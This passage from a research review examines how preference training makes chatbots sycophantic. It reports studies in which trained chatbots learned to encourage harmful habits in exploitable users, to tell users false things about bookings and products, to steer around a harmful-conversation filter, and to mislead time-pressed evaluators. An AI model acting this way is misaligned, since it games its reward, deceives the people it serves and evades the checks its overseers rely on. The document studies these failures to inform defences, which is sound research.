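Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the previous section's worked example, but that example concerned only false beliefs, while much of the agreement that raters favoured in the first two datasets was with valid claims.

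Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally want flattery. They also warn that if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on raters' good choices may come to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Developers could guard against this by adding more comparisons in which the user is mistaken. The audit did not test this, since it involved no training on the three datasets.

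Using raters who did not write the prompt may help less than Shapira and colleagues hoped. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers two responses to a stranger's misconception, one that explained the error and one that argued convincingly for it. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because the workers could not look anything up and the researchers had picked each misleading response as the best of 4,096. Still, independent raters cannot reliably reward a correction if they don't know which response is right.

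### Style, automated judges and tired raters

Reward models can also exaggerate preferences that raters barely have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared people's choices with those of four reward models on 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

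The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used jargon, raters chose it 54% of the time. They may have chosen some of those responses for their content, but a reward model can still learn to give higher scores to jargon itself.

People favoured flattering responses in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models did so about as often. Language models acting as judges favoured them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Developers who replace human raters with such judges to save money may therefore add a bias that the raters did not have.

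A judge's instructions can also contribute to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised one of 20 values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at 1,000. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects.

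Human raters' preferences may change over a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Suppose a fifth of comparisons come from strained raters, who choose such responses 15 percentage points more often than usual. If the usual rate is 50%, the overall rate rises three points to 53%, and the score of these responses rises by 0.12.

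There is no direct evidence yet that this happens to preference raters, since most reports of strain come from content moderators. The proposed audit would look for drift within a rater's session and for sudden changes that many raters share. Developers are best placed to run it because they know who rated what and when. They could also randomise the order of prompts, so that a series of distressing prompts late in the day is not mistaken for a change in the rater.

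### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding new comparisons to the training data. They took a response that raters had rejected, rewrote it to include a bias such as jargon, and again labelled it as the worse response. This gave the reward model examples in which the response with jargon was the worse one. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with little change in general performance. The largest improvements were for vagueness and jargon.

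For flattery, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models had favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, and the new training widened the difference. This may be an improvement if people are wrong to like flattery, but agreement with raters cannot show whether they are because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

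Developers must also know which biases to look for. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one response above another. They tested each reason by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passed if both changes moved the scores as expected. Reasons from even the best version of their method passed less than half the time.

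He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, overconfident wording and repeating the user's details back to them. They fine-tuned three reward models against the biases they had found. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of responses designed to fool reward models.

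| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | All categories | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | Sycophancy | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral | All categories | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral | Sycophancy | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork | All categories | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork | Sycophancy | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

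Ordinary extra data produced 60% to 71% of the overall gain, so targeting the biases added less than the comparison with the original models suggests. Ordinary data also made all three models worse at resisting sycophancy. Targeted data avoided this for two of them, but they improved only slightly over the originals. One reason may be that none of the six preferences was for agreeing with a false claim.

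One of the six was a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as a claim to be 80% to 90% confident. He and colleagues treat this as a superficial way to seem credible. But such statements help users when the figures are accurate, and a reward model that learned to penalize all of them would discourage useful answers. These tests measured reward models, so they do not show how a chatbot trained with the corrected scores would behave.

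### What optimisation did to Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy through the training of Claude 2, a commercial assistant from Anthropic. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, including repeating a user's mistake without correcting it. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must have contributed.

Selecting the best of up to 32 responses with the same reward model instead reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including the repetition of mistakes, which had increased during reinforcement learning. The result of optimisation therefore depended on the method and the starting model as well as the reward model's scores, as the theory predicts.

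When the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the reward model selected less sycophantic responses, but it still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred truthful ones.

### Targeting exploitable users

Paid raters usually judge responses to other people's prompts, so a model cannot adapt to the individual who will rate it. When companies train on feedback from their own users, the rater is the person in the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated the possible effects of training on user feedback.

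They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, and had a language model play the users and rate the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they collected new conversations with the current chatbot, then trained it toward the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

In the main experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking or gambling. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. Each conversation included a profile with hints that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to the rest.

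Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users, so the chatbot could get the highest ratings only by treating the gameable 2% differently from the rest. The selection method may have made this easier to learn. If it ranked all conversations together, the gameable users could have supplied up to a third of the top-rated sixteenth of conversations.

Williams and colleagues then varied the cues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

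- In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the first group even faster than when the profile described them as gullible.
- In another, there was no profile and the opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed it after two.
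- When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The chatbot therefore needed only a cue that predicted people's ratings, not a theory of what makes them vulnerable. In the colour experiment, that cue was perfect. Real cues are probably much weaker, since traits and fitted parameters have predicted susceptibility poorly. A chatbot that relied on them would misjudge many users, and might gain too little reward from targeting to learn to do it at all.

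Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it failed in a scenario where a booking tool always broke down. Instead of learning to tell users that their booking had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk them out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

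Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original, because these tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The extra safety data improved the scores of chatbots that remained harmful. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning would not have been a reliable check, since it nearly always presented harmful replies as good for the user. It would be more useful to compare the chatbot's replies to different kinds of users in the conversations the company trains on.

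The experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit even a rare weakness in the feedback, without anyone modelling the users or intending them harm. It cannot show how many real people reward harmful encouragement, because Williams and colleagues wrote that tendency into the simulated users. It also does not show whether a real person would follow the advice, and some details were unrealistic, such as the booking tool that never worked.

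### Real people who approve of bad answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human evaluators instead of simulated ones. They asked 35 people to check answers about long passages and 10 students to check computer programs, all under time limits. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely rose. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

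These results may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their findings also weaken the support for simulations by Williams and colleagues, a team that included Carroll, which had cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people.

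A shopping experiment gives better evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one chatbot on ratings a simulated customer gave right after the conversation. It learned to make false claims, for example that a television had the 8K resolution a customer required. They trained a second chatbot on ratings the simulated customer gave after making a decision and seeing how it turned out. Then 200 people shopped with one chatbot or the other.

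| Outcome for real shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, although one had led them to much worse decisions. An immediate rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot influences that expectation. If the customer rates the chatbot after seeing an outcome that does not depend on its claims, false claims no longer help its rating. The outcome can be simulated, as it was in training, so nobody has to make a bad purchase.

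This remedy suits decisions with a clear result. A shopper can check whether a television has the required resolution, but someone who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Later ratings also help only if the person can recognise a bad outcome, and someone who has adopted a false belief may not be able to. The experiment was simple, with prepared answers to a few set questions, and a language model supplied all the ratings used in training.

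Developers could instead try to change how raters choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether people can learn to follow the preference model that an algorithm assumes, and whether rewording the question has the same effect. Rewording moved people's choices toward the assumed model, but the effect was significant only for certain models in certain settings. The experiments used tasks that involve a series of decisions. The method would help less when raters compare single chatbot responses, because the preference models then make mostly the same predictions. It also would not remove a steady preference for flattery.

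### When better answers carry a bias

Raters can strengthen a model's bias without sharing it if the bias tends to appear in the better responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this with a harmless example in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its responses with the word "AI" were better than those without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by helpfulness and safety. When two responses were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. Training the model on these rankings still raised the share of responses that contained the word from 19% to 100%.

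GPT-4.1 chose the good responses, which usually contained the word. A comparison records which response won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word too. A survey of human raters found the same pattern. They preferred a response with the word to one without it in 36% of comparisons, and the reverse in about 1%.

Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models as replacements, all of which scored a response lower when the word was added without improving it. Selecting the best of several responses still made the word more common, because the best response usually contained it. When the researchers made responses with and without the word equally good, the increase disappeared.

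The same thing happened with nine other biases, including promoting brands and claiming that one sex is superior. Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist such problems did not stop it. Two of them limited the word to 59% and 67% of responses, but the responses also improved much less. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model similarly reduced the improvement.

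The mechanism could apply to sycophancy, though Hahm and colleagues did not test this. If a model writes fuller and clearer answers when it agrees with a user, impartial raters will tend to choose those answers, and training will favour agreement. Removing raters' biases would not help in this case. Developers would have to compare agreeing and correcting answers of equal quality, or improve the corrections before asking raters to choose.

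Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias. They leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link, and it is unclear how often one arises in practice. The experiment does not require the model to intend to protect its own biases, although the word "tampering" suggests such an intention.

### Deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In May, the company wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

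OpenAI trained an assistant on its users' ratings, and the assistant became more agreeable. This is the closest real parallel to the simulations by Williams and colleagues. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed. It also gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

A study that Anthropic published in January 2026 suggests that such ratings might reward conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It looked for signs of this risk in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Ratings were lower when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's judgement and regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to rate their conversations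 favourably, so waiting for the consequences would not have corrected their ratings.

Users choose which conversations to rate, so these ratings may not represent everyone. Experiments avoid that problem. In a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its responses more highly and were more willing to use it again. Their preference was clearer than in most datasets of paid ratings, perhaps because they were judging advice about their own lives.

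Assistants can also become more agreeable without further training when they receive information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, many of which contained mistaken or doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

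In the persuasion trials, a profile made a chatbot's arguments only slightly more effective, but here it changed what the assistant would endorse. A profile may therefore affect users more by weakening an assistant's corrections than by improving its arguments. The simplest remedy is to leave the profile out when a user asks about facts, though developers would need to check that this does not make other answers worse.

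The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so in 34% of cases, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. Assistants may thus be least likely to correct the people who are least likely to look for a correction elsewhere. But the messages were artificial and written to provoke agreement, so these rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

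### Whether a cognitive model predicted any of this

No study described here shows a trained policy exploiting a human bias that a cognitive model had predicted. Shapira and colleagues predicted which prompts would produce more sycophancy, but they used a reward model's scores, not a model of how people judge. Williams and colleagues knew which weakness their chatbot might exploit because they had built that weakness into the simulated users.

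Liang and colleagues came closer to predicting susceptibility. They argued in advance that immediate ratings would reward false optimism, and real shoppers then rated a misleading chatbot highly. But their argument was a general one about what customers can foresee, and they did not fit a model to people's choices to predict which claims would mislead people or who would be misled. Dezfouli and colleagues fit such a model, but they trained their adversary expressly to steer people, whereas the concern with RLHF is that a policy trained only for approval will find the same weaknesses.

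People in the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues misjudged the strength of evidence. If raters do the same and reward the answers that convince them, training on their approval should favour several weak arguments over one decisive fact. Researchers could test this directly by recording the prediction, training one model on approval and another on verified correctness, and counting both kinds of argument before and after training.
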